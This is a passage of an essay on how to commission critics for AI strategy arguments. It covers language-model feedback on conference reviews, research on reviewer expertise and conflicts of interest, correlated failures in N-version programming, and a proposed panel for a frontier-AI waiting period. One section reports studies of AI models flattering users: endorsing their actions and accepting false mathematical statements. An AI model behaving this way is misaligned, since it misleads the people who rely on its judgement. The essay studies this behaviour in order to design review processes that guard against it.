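Language models are cheap and quick, and they can read a long argument many times. The largest trial of using them to help reviewers took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, where Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly chose about half of the roughly 45,000 reviews to receive automated feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025).

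The system looked for vague or unprofessional comments and for questions the submitted work already answered. Two models drafted the feedback, another merged the drafts, another removed petty or inaccurate points, and a last one put the result in order. The system took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and the submitting authors never saw it.

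Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect, because it leaves out the roughly 16% of reviews that were chosen for feedback but received none, mostly because the system rated them good enough already. If none of those reviewers made changes, the share revised across the whole chosen group was about 22%, or 13 points above the control group. Reviewers who made changes added 80 words on average. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

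The trial by Thakkar and colleagues shows that a model can help a human critic say what they mean and spot some misreadings. A commissioner could use one this way before the author sees a review, for perhaps a few dollars. But the trial doesn't show whether a model can find a flaw that the human critics missed, because the researchers designed the system not to suggest new criticisms. The system used a model from June 2024, and the much stronger models released since might do better at both jobs.

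Language models can also help two sides identify where they disagree. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe a dispute between psychologists about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The open question was whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. Language models extracted each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two studies that varied the faces and the participants' communities. The overestimate was larger when the group was also a local minority, and the two camps' levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

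The project had no comparison group working without AI, as Mellers and colleagues point out, so the models may have added little. The experiments probably did most to bring the two sides together, and no experiment can test whether a 60-day wait prevents a catastrophe. The steps before the experiments would carry over to AI strategy more easily. A model could have compared Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the book and listed which of the book's claims depend on a fast takeoff. Harms did roughly this by hand after the review appeared. Each side would still have to approve the list. The psychologists also saw the model as an impartial observer that could make the process seem fairer, but a model may seem impartial without being so.

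### Whether models make the same mistakes

Approval from five leading language models is much weaker evidence for a premise than approval from five independent critics, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers attract people as well as models, so shared training can't explain the whole difference. But more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

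Models also tend to agree with the person using them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested a task closer to reviewing, using competition problems altered so that the statement to prove was false. GPT-5, the best model tested, still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models may well do better at mathematics, where a mistake is easy to demonstrate and train against. Developers would find it harder to train a model to resist a doubtful premise about how rival companies will behave.

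Asking a model "what is wrong with my argument?" reveals that the argument is the user's own, which may affect the answer. The commissioner can see how much it does by submitting the same text twice, once as their own work and once as the work of someone they disagree with. Objections that appear both times are more credible than ones that appear only when the user seems to want them. It also helps to plant a few mistakes in the text first, such as a wrong multiplication or a conclusion that needs an unstated premise. A model that misses the planted mistakes has probably missed real ones too.

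### Is a language model an insider?

A model's expertise in the field is almost purely interactional, because it learned the field's language entirely from text. It isn't subject to the filter that removes sceptical people from the audience, because it was trained on the later arguments whether or not it "accepted" the earlier ones. But the filter had already affected the text it was trained on. If believers write most of the detailed work on a premise, as titotal found for existential risk from AI, a model will have seen many more careful arguments for the premise than against it. On other premises, such as whether a new federal agency can act quickly, its training text will include a great deal by people with no interest in AI.

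A language model may be an insider on one premise and an outsider on another, as people can be, and the commissioner can test this directly. One way is to remove the author's name and probabilities, give the model each premise on its own and ask how likely it is. The commissioner should then ask about the opposite claim in a fresh session, because a model that gives 80% to both a premise and its denial is responding to the wording of the question. If the model consistently gives a premise a high probability, the review should treat it as an insider on that premise, and the panel needs a human critic who doubts the premise.

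Companies also shape their models' opinions after pretraining, and some of those companies have a stake in the argument. If Claude reviewed Amodei's waiting period, it would be judging a proposal by the head of the company that made it. OpenAI's models are made by a competitor that the same law would bind. Either company's model could favor one side even if the company didn't intend it to, so the commissioner should run the test on models from several developers, including at least one that the law would not cover.

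## Who should pick the critics, and how close to the work they should be

Choosing individual critics is awkward in AI strategy because those who know a subject well usually know the people who write about it too. They have worked for the same organisations, taken money from the same foundations and commented on each other's drafts.

A critic can be close to the work by studying the same subject, or close to the author by knowing them personally. Research on grant and journal reviewing suggests that these two kinds of closeness can have opposite effects. Most of this research comes from medicine and biology, and most of it measures how high or low reviewers score. A reviewer may give a low score because of a real flaw, high standards or dislike of the approach, and none of the studies below counted the mistakes that reviewers caught. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence about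 a commissioned review, which should produce objections rather than a grade.

### Close to the subject

The cleanest evidence comes from a grant competition at an American medical school. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals. Those who had never published on endocrine disease scored them 0.37 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than those who had. Boudreau and colleagues also measured how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own work by comparing its keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. The most distant evaluators scored about one point higher than the closest, a sizeable difference given that the standard deviation of all the scores was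 2.6 points.

Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more in a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are problems. Rivalry, which they also considered, fits the results less well, because a rival should be especially hard on the closest work, and scores instead fell steadily as proposals got closer to the evaluator's specialism. They had no independent measure of quality, so they could not check whether the specialists' extra doubts were correct. All their evaluators were accomplished medical researchers, so the experiment compares neighbouring specialisms and gives little evidence about how a lawyer would review a forecast of AI progress.

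The most novel proposals also scored lower. This finding is less secure, because novelty can't be randomly assigned and the effect nearly disappears without statistical controls for the author's record and the proposal's topic. If the effect is real, it matters for AI strategy, where many arguments are unfamiliar. Recruiting outsiders might not help, since Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that distant and close evaluators differed in how they treated novel proposals. A commissioner should ask critics for specific objections, because a low overall score may only reflect the argument's unfamiliarity.

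Specialists can be harsher even when they know whose work they are judging. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers saw the applicants' names and rated their own expertise. The most expert reviewers scored applications 0.84 points more harshly on a five-point scale than the least expert. But nine in ten reviewers rated themselves in the top quarter of the expertise scale, and across that quarter the difference was only about 0.3 points. Pairs of more expert reviewers were no more likely than other pairs to agree on which applications deserved funding.

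The economist Danielle Li seems to have found the opposite at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Li's method, detailed in a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, was to count a reviewer as close if they had cited the applicant in the previous five years. For each close permanent committee member, the applicant's chance of funding rose by 3.1% in the draft and 2.2% in the published version. Committees with close members also told good applications from bad ones more accurately.

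Li measured quality by counting citations to papers that the applicants published on the same work, whether or not they won the grant. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding the closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. So these reviewers' information slightly outweighed their bias.

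A fourth study, *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024), compared reviewers' scores with what happened after funding. It covered 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and used a language model to measure how closely each proposal's text matched the reviewer's publications.

| Study | What counted as close | Reviewers knew the applicant's name | Outcome | Closer reviewers were |
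|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Shared keywords | No | Individual scores | Harsher |
| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer's own rating | Yes | Individual scores | Harsher |
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | Committee decisions | More favourable |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Similar text | Yes | Individual scores | Slightly more favourable |

Blinding can't fully explain the conflict, because Gallo's reviewers knew the names and were still harsher. The outcome each study measured may matter more. In a committee, a member who likes an application can persuade colleagues to support it, which a study of separate scores would miss. Li's definition of closeness probably matters too. People mostly cite work they find useful, so a reviewer who has cited an applicant may respect that person as well as know the subject.

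None of this explains why reviewers close to the work were slightly generous at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The foundation did not assign proposals at random, so the specialists may have received better ones. Overall, specialists often seem to be harsher, but not always.

Franzoni and colleagues also found that only the scores of the quarter of reviewers closest to the work clearly predicted how many publications and citations a funded project would later produce. These specialists were generally accurate when they were negative, but made large errors when they were enthusiastic. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, yet predicted no better than other reviewers. Outcomes were known only for funded proposals, and the study's correction for this relies on debatable assumptions about reviewers' workloads. Still, the results give a commissioner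 some reason to take a specialist's objection more seriously than a specialist's praise, and to be wary of recruiting a famous name from another subject.

Li, like Franzoni and colleagues, relied heavily on citations to judge quality, and many of those citations come from other specialists. If everyone in a field accepted the same false premise, work built on it could still be cited widely. Their results therefore can't show that specialists would notice such a premise.

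Many premises in AI strategy are also forecasts, and knowledge of the field may help less with these. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied predictions of the results of 100 research projects. Expertise in the field did not make people more accurate, and more confident people were slightly less accurate. A commissioner therefore has less reason to insist on a specialist for a premise about how rival companies will respond to a law than for one based on technical measurements.

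### Close to the author

Personal ties seem to make reviewers kinder. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) uses the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. It measures how far each reviewer was from a manuscript's authors in the co-authorship network. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the authors was one step away, a co-author of a co-author was two, and everyone else counted as three.

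Reviewers scored manuscripts from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). Among reviewers of the same manuscript, each step away from the authors lowered the score by about 0.11 points. In the first round, former co-authors scored manuscripts 0.42 points higher on average than reviewers of the same manuscripts who were at least three steps away. The estimated chance of recommending rejection was 7.1% for former co-authors and 20.4% for the most distant group.

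*PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge only whether the work is scientifically valid, so their preferences for certain topics should not have mattered much. Former co-authors presumably also knew the subject better than most. If knowing the subject makes reviewers harsher, as Boudreau and colleagues found, the effect of the personal tie was strong enough to outweigh that harshness.

Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that close reviewers were kinder because scientists who are close in the network tend to belong to the same school of thought, and so find the same methods convincing. They think this explains the pattern better than favouritism does. Reviewers two steps away were still kinder than those three steps away, although they had little to gain from helping someone they had never worked with. The journal also had no limit on how many papers it could publish, so authors weren't competing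 for space. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people two steps apart may well be friends. The study also can't show whether the close reviewers were too kind or the distant ones too harsh, since it had no independent measure of validity.

If they are right, barring the author's collaborators would leave much of the problem in place, because the remaining critics could all be strangers to the author and still accept the same premises. An AI strategist may have learned the subject from the same essays and courses as the author without the two ever having met. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend recruiting reviewers from different professional networks, which for a strategy argument would mean people with different teachers, employers and funders.

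The effect is also small compared with the ordinary disagreement between reviewers. A reviewer's prominence and distance from the authors together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript. A critic's past work with the author is therefore a very poor guide to whether a particular review is fair.

### When authors nominate their own reviewers

*PLOS ONE* used to ask authors to suggest reviewers, which editors could use or ignore. Many of the same researchers studied the results in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) and used almost the same set of neuroscience manuscripts. AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review* reports a similar analysis of more than 35,000 submissions to 37 journals between January 2024 and June 2025.

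| Who suggested the reviewers | Accepted at *PLOS ONE* | Accepted by AIP Publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Authors suggested all of them | 89% | 89% |
| Authors suggested some | 79% | 78% |
| Authors suggested none | 67% | 61% |

Differences between the manuscripts may explain part of these gaps. At *PLOS ONE*, author-suggested reviewers accepted 46% of invitations, compared with 59% for reviewers the editor found. Some may have declined to avoid criticising a weak manuscript by someone they knew, in which case the manuscripts they did review would have been stronger on average. But author-suggested reviewers were also more favourable than the editors' choices when both reviewed the same manuscript. At *PLOS ONE* they gave scores about 0.2 points higher, and at AIP Publishing they recommended rejection 12% of the time, compared with 18% for the editors' choices.

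Reviewers suggested by authors did not write clearly worse reviews than those chosen by editors. Schroter, Tite and colleagues (2006), in *Differences in review quality and recommendations for publication between peer reviewers*, compared 788 reviews of 329 manuscripts at ten biomedical journals. They found no significant difference in quality, although author-suggested reviewers were more likely to recommend acceptance. Editors at *PLOS ONE* rated reviews from author-suggested reviewers slightly lower, but they knew which reviewers they had picked themselves, which may have affected their ratings.

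An author's nominee can probably write a competent review, and the commissioner can use its objections while giving little weight to its verdict. But the commissioner can't see any objection that a friendly reviewer thought of and left out. Publishing the reviews doesn't seem to solve this. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers suggested by authors were more likely than other reviewers to recommend acceptance, and that this gap was larger at the *BMJ*, which used open review, than at journals with blinded review.

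Authors also seem to know who will be hard on them. For about a quarter of the *PLOS ONE* manuscripts, the authors named people they did not want as reviewers. Editors seldom used these people, but 42 manuscripts had a review from one of them and another from an editor's choice. The unwanted reviewers scored those manuscripts 0.8 points lower than the editors' choices did, a gap almost four times as large as the one between authors' and editors' choices. The sample is small, and some of the unwanted reviewers may have held grudges, but others may have known exactly where the work was weak. A commissioner should ask the author to list both preferred and unwanted reviewers, and pay particular attention to the unwanted ones.

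### Choosing the person who chooses

The author should therefore suggest critics but not select them. Mixed panels had acceptance rates roughly halfway between those of the other two kinds, so adding an independent critic probably doesn't cancel the effect of a friendly one. On a small panel, one critic nominated by the author is enough, and the published review should identify that person as the author's nominee.

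A funder has a wider view of the field and can pay people for work they would not do for free. How far to trust its choice of critics depends on what it has already decided. A foundation still considering whether to act on an argument has good reason to find the flaws first. One that has spent millions on the conclusion, or that employs the author, may prefer critics who will suggest improvements. A funder can resist that preference, as Open Philanthropy did when it chose some of Carlsmith's reviewers because it expected them to disagree. But even when a funder wants disagreement, critics who hope for a grant may soften what they write.

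An independent editor avoids most of these problems. The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded by the economist David Reinstein, is a working example. It organises public evaluations of research that is already online, mostly in economics and other social sciences, but does not publish the research itself. Its team looks for work that could influence important decisions. An evaluation manager then recruits evaluators for each paper, usually two, with expertise in different parts of it. The Unjournal pays them, and they can sign their reports or stay anonymous.

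Each evaluator writes a report and rates the paper on several scales, giving a range for each rating to show how unsure they are. The authors can respond, the manager writes a summary, and The Unjournal publishes everything together. Because it never accepts or rejects papers, an evaluator can't get a paper published as a favour to its author.

For an AI strategy argument, the most useful part of The Unjournal's process to copy is the manager, who is neither the author nor the person paying for the conclusion. The ratings are less useful, since a percentile for "methods" would not help Congress judge whether a 60-day wait is long enough. Independence is a matter of degree. The Unjournal has received money from funders who support work on AI risk, and a manager who knows AI strategy well enough to find good critics will probably know the author. A commissioner could appoint a manager from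 a neighbouring field, such as technology regulation, and give them an adviser who knows the AI literature. The adviser could propose critics and explain who works with whom, and the manager would make the decisions.

An open call reaches people nobody on the commissioner's side has heard of, and it is a cheap way to find factual errors. But volunteers are a skewed sample, so the editor should use the call to collect objections and find candidates, and never report how many respondents agreed with the author.

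Invited critics also select themselves to some extent, as the refusals at *PLOS ONE* show. The editor should record whom they invited, who declined and why. If six economists decline to review a premise and a seventh reviews it favorably, readers should know that the other six declined. One or two of them may be willing to explain why in a paragraph.

### A conflict rule that leaves someone to ask

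AIP Publishing advises authors not to suggest as reviewers their colleagues, close professional contacts or anyone they have written with in the past five years. That is reasonable in physics, where there are usually other specialists to ask. In AI strategy, excluding everyone with such ties might remove most of the people who understand a particular premise. Li made a similar point about the NIH in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), warning that you "lose too much information" if people who work closely together can't review each other.

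A workable rule would bar critics only if they stand to gain or lose something substantial from the review's verdict. This would exclude the author's employees, employers, business partners, relatives and close friends, as well as anyone who helped write the argument or has a large investment that depends on it. It would also exclude people waiting for a grant decision from the author or the author's funder. Having taken that funder's money in the past would not be enough to exclude someone, because in a field with few large funders that would remove too many people.

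Everyone else may review the argument if they declare their ties in print, including past employers, shared funders, joint publications from the last five years and comments on earlier drafts. Co-authorship alone is a poor guide to ties in AI strategy, where people often exchange ideas through blog posts and private documents, so the editor should also check the acknowledgements in the author's and the candidate's recent work. This takes perhaps an hour per candidate.

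If a critic with a declared tie reviews a premise, someone without such a tie should review it too, preferably someone from a different school of thought. The editor has to have no significant ties to the author, because a biased editor can affect every review.

For Amodei's waiting period, the rule clearly bars Anthropic's staff and shareholders. It also bars employees of competing AI companies if the proposed law would affect their pay or shares, though the editor can still send their published objections to the panel. METR's evaluators are a harder case. They are well placed to judge the premise about what people can learn during the wait, but the plan for embedded evaluators could bring METR more work, and METR needs the companies' cooperation to do its job.

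It would probably be better to let an evaluator with a declared interest review the premise that 90 days is long enough, though a strict editor would exclude anyone with such an interest. It would probably also be better to pair the evaluator with someone who has tested dangerous systems elsewhere, such as an aviation safety engineer with no connection to Anthropic. If the evaluator doubts the premise, the objection deserves particular weight because it comes from a specialist who had reasons to be kind.

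## How many critics to recruit, and from which groups

A commissioner with money for two critics may wonder whether to pair an AI evaluator with an aviation safety engineer or with a second evaluator. The answer depends on how often the two critics in each pair would overlook the same flaws. Software engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, because some aircraft and railways run two separately written programs in the hope that they won't both fail at once.

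### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority result if the outputs differ. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but few people outside safety-critical engineering took it up, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people are trying it again. The expense looks worthwhile if the versions fail independently, because two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would then fail together once in a million.

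In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of these tests. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests, but this happened in 1,255. In two tests, eight versions failed together.

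Using two universities did not prevent this. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, when chance would have produced about two. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but on a computer with limited precision they occasionally give different answers. The programmers' assumption that they were interchangeable is much like a shared premise in a strategy argument, a reasonable belief that nobody thought to check.

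Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degree courses, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also had faults in common with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result comes from one small program. But Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, cite a 1991 experiment that also found strongly dependent failures.

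### Why similar critics miss the same flaws

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained how this could happen without any contact between the programmers. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and colleagues then applied the model to people who look for faults in a single program, which is close to what reviewers do.

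Let *a*(*i*) be the chance that one kind of critic misses flaw *i*, and *b*(*i*) the chance that another kind misses it. If the two critics work separately, they both miss that flaw with probability *a*(*i*) × *b*(*i*). Averaging over all the flaws gives:

P(both miss) = average of *a* × average of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive if the same flaws are hard for both critics, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. With two critics of the same kind, the covariance becomes the variance of *a*, which can't be negative. So two similar critics never do better than independent ones, and in practice they always do worse, because some flaws are harder for them than others. Running one language model twice is an extreme case, and even models from different companies share many errors.

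In an example with invented numbers, half of an argument's flaws are in premises that insiders share, and the other half are technical. An insider finds 10% of the flawed premises and 60% of the technical flaws. An outsider finds 50% of the flawed premises and 10% of the technical flaws. If one of each reviews the argument, both will miss 45% of the flawed premises (0.9 × 0.5) and 36% of the technical flaws (0.4 × 0.9), or 40.5% of all the flaws. The formula gives the same answer from the average miss rates of 65% and 70% and the covariance of −0.05 (0.65 × 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.405).

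| Panel | Flaws caught | Flaws caught if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two insiders | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Two outsiders | 47% | 51% |
| One of each | 59.5% | 54.5% |
| Four insiders | 66% | 82% |
| Two of each | 83% | 79% |

The outsider is the better choice for the second critic, even though an outsider alone catches 30% of flaws and an insider alone catches 35%. A commissioner who hired four insiders and assumed they were independent would expect them to catch 82% of the flaws, but they would catch 66%, and most of the flaws they missed would be in the premises they share.

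Four to six critics seems a sensible range. By the same numbers, a panel split as evenly as possible catches about 73% of flaws with three critics, 83% with four, 89% with five and 93% with six. A seventh critic adds less than three points. Six insiders catch 73%, no more than a mixed panel of three. Real panels won't follow these figures closely, because nobody has measured how many flaws any kind of critic finds in an AI strategy argument.

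### A test on railway signals

There is some evidence that mixing methods helps. Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two railway signalling programs. The experimenters had put eight faults into each program. One group of students read the code, and another ran the program and watched what it did. The table gives the share of faults that pairs of students would miss, calculated from how often individuals missed each fault.

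| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

Code readers were slightly better than testers on both programs, yet replacing one of a pair of code readers with a tester improved the pair's results, because the two groups found different faults hard. Four of the sixteen faults involved a rule for labelling the routes trains take. Code readers missed these 70% of the time and testers 29%. Code readers missed the other twelve 33% of the time and testers 55%.

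In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, and the mixed pair still did best. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the case Eckhardt and Lee described, where everyone uses the same method, is in general the worst one, even when the covariance isn't negative. This holds when the methods are about equally good. If one is much better, two critics who use it can beat a mixed pair.

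The experiment also shows a weakness in the illustration above, which treats all flaws of one type as equally hard to find. When Littlewood and colleagues applied that simplification to the railway data, they got a miss rate of 20.7% for two code readers. The correct figure, with both programs combined, was 24.4%. For a mixed pair, the simplification made almost no difference. The illustration therefore probably overstates the performance of any panel with two or more critics of one kind, and the 83% for the panel with two of each is best read as an upper limit.

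### When mixing stops paying

An outsider who finds almost no flaws adds too little to justify a place on the panel. In the illustration, one insider finds 35% of the flaws. Adding an outsider who finds 5% of each type would raise that to only 38%, while adding a second insider would raise it to 51.5%. To be a better choice than the second insider, an outsider has to find about 32% of the flawed premises. If three insiders have already reviewed the argument, that threshold drops to about 14%, because a fourth insider would mostly find the same flaws again.

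Outsiders also take up more of everyone else's time. Suppose that briefing an outsider and sorting out their misreadings doubles what they cost. The commissioner could then hire three insiders for the price of one insider and one outsider. The three insiders would catch 60% of the flaws, about the same as the mixed pair, so the choice matters little if the budget is tiny and the outsider needs a lot of help. A larger mixed panel is still clearly better, because two of each would cost as much as six insiders but catch 83% of the flaws rather than 73%. The commissioner would need eleven insiders to beat that mixed panel.

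Maximising the share of flaws caught may be a mistake, since some flaws matter far more than others. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a method can find many small faults without making a program much more reliable. In a strategy argument, a wrong multiplication may change a delay by a few weeks, while a false premise may make the whole recommendation pointless. If each flawed premise counts three times as much as a technical flaw, two outsiders catch 61% of the weighted total, one insider and one outsider 57%, and two insiders 35%. With four critics, the best panel would be one insider and three outsiders, at 84%. A commissioner who mainly fears a false premise should therefore favour outsiders but keep at least one insider.

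### Estimating what nobody found

After the reviews arrive, the commissioner will want to know how many flaws remain. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. The same sum works for critics. If one finds *n*<sub>1</sub> flaws, the other finds *n*<sub>2</sub> and they have *m* in common, the estimated total is:

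*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

Suppose one insider finds 10 flaws and another finds 8, with 6 in common. The first found 6 of the second's 8, so the first seems to find about three-quarters of all flaws. If 10 flaws are three-quarters of the total, there are about 13. The two have found 12 between them, so the review looks nearly finished.

That conclusion depends on the critics missing flaws independently. If the argument also has ten flaws in premises that both insiders accept, neither will find them, and the estimate will still be 13. Even a small chance of finding such flaws doesn't improve the estimate much. In the earlier illustration, suppose the argument has 20 flaws, ten of each type. Each insider finds seven on average and they have 3.7 in common, which again gives an estimate of about 13. Together they have found ten and would expect about three more, but nearly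 ten remain.

Critics of different kinds produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. An insider would find seven flaws and an outsider six, with only about one in common, which gives an estimated total of 38. With so little overlap, one more or one fewer shared flaw would change the estimate enormously. Misreadings also inflate the estimate if the commissioner counts them as flaws, because two critics rarely make the same one.

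So a commissioner shouldn't tell readers that a review has found 90% of an argument's flaws. Overlap between critics' lists of flaws is still useful for deciding whom to hire next. If two machine-learning researchers find nearly the same flaws, a third will probably add little, and the money should go to someone from another field.

### Writing before reading the other reviews

This arithmetic assumes that the critics work separately. If they read each other's reviews first, even critics from different groups can end up looking for the same things.

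*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes two experiments in real grant competitions at a research university, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Evaluators scored a proposal, saw other evaluators' scores and could then change their own. The experimenters varied whether the other scores were higher or lower. Evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. It made no measurable difference whether the other evaluators were close to them in expertise.

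For a funder choosing projects, this makes decisions more cautious. The effect on a commissioned review is less obvious, because the critics are there to find faults. In their written explanations, evaluators who saw low scores paid more attention to uncovering weaknesses, while those who saw neutral or high scores wrote more about strengths and about confidence in their own judgement. A favourable review from a respected insider could therefore stop an outsider from looking hard for faults, and a harsh one could lead five critics to focus on the same weakness. Either could also make the panel's verdict seem more unanimous than it was.

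The critics should send the editor their full reviews, including any probabilities, before seeing anyone else's. The editor can then circulate all the reviews together and ask each critic for a short follow-up note listing anything they now want to add or withdraw. The commissioner gets independent reviews and also learns what the critics notice when they read a harsh one.

People who have committed themselves in writing may refuse to change their minds. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) tested this in a randomised trial and found no clear sign that reviewers stick to their first scores. In one category, 41% of participants changed their score and 57% changed their comments. The scores varied more than the experimenters had planned for, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also note that reviewers may defend their first position more stubbornly when colleagues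 can see it. The editor could reduce that pressure by leaving the names off until the second notes are in.

### A panel for Amodei's waiting period

Some criticism of Amodei's proposal is already available without recruiting anyone. Lifland and Häggström both complain that the waits are far too short, and both would prefer to stop. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming slowly only if the talks fail. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's safety standards fall far short.

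Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. The dispute is real, and the panel should read the published replies. But three capable people have already made the case for going further, and a fourth who agreed with them would probably add little.

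People further from AI safety have raised different objections. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote Sacks, who calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, but that these costs make no sense for the many small custom models businesses now use. This seems to misread Amodei's essay, which proposes duties for companies that build frontier models. But it is fair to ask which models a law would cover. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that people can download and modify. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress extended the rules to those models.

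In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad, but it gives a reviewer reason to ask whether a wait that applies to everyone would help whoever is ahead when it starts. None of the six premises in Amodei's case covers that question.

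A panel of six could give every premise two readers with different backgrounds:

| Premise | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research and could soon outrun human control | Machine-learning researcher | Unassigned critic |
| Developers and evaluators can use the extra time to make models safer | Model evaluator | Aviation safety engineer |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough to matter | Machine-learning researcher | China specialist |
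| Rivals will not use the wait to get ahead | China specialist | Former regulator |
| A government can write and enforce the rule | Former regulator | Aviation safety engineer |
| Careful developers can make the risks very small, so slowing beats stopping | Aviation safety engineer | Unassigned critic |

The machine-learning researcher should be someone who expects a shortage of computing power or slow experiments to hold back AI research. The published estimates of a 60-day wait rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so the researcher should be someone who doesn't rely on it. The China specialist also reads the premise about the length of the delay, because a delay is acceptable only if the American lead is long enough to cover it.

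One reason to recruit the aviation engineer is that the model evaluator would probably have to declare an interest. Aviation engineers know how long it takes to find the cause of a failure and prove that a repair works. They have also spent their careers being regulated, so they may notice problems with enforcement that a former official would overlook. The former regulator, ideally one who has seen an agency fail, should also address Sacks's question about small models.

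The unassigned critic can attack any part of the argument and can also take up the commercial interest that Karpf raised. This critic should be someone who doubts the whole picture of superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out such a view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to matter a great deal, as electricity and the internet did, but object to treating it as something like a separate species. A critic who agrees with them will probably go straight to the first and last premises, so the table lists the unassigned critic there. The editor should ask this critic to read the middle premises as if the first were true.

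With money for only five critics, the commissioner could drop the machine-learning researcher and give those premises to the evaluator, since insiders have already published the most about them. With money for four, the commissioner would have to drop the engineer too. The evaluator should then come from a university and have no contracts with AI companies, because no critic without an interest would be left to check the evaluator's work on the second premise. The other three would be the China specialist, the former regulator and the unassigned sceptic. Only one of the four would be an insider on the technical questions, which is reasonable if the commissioner is more worried about a false premise than about a wrong number.

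## How much of a critic's time to buy: the criticism of the AI 2027 forecast

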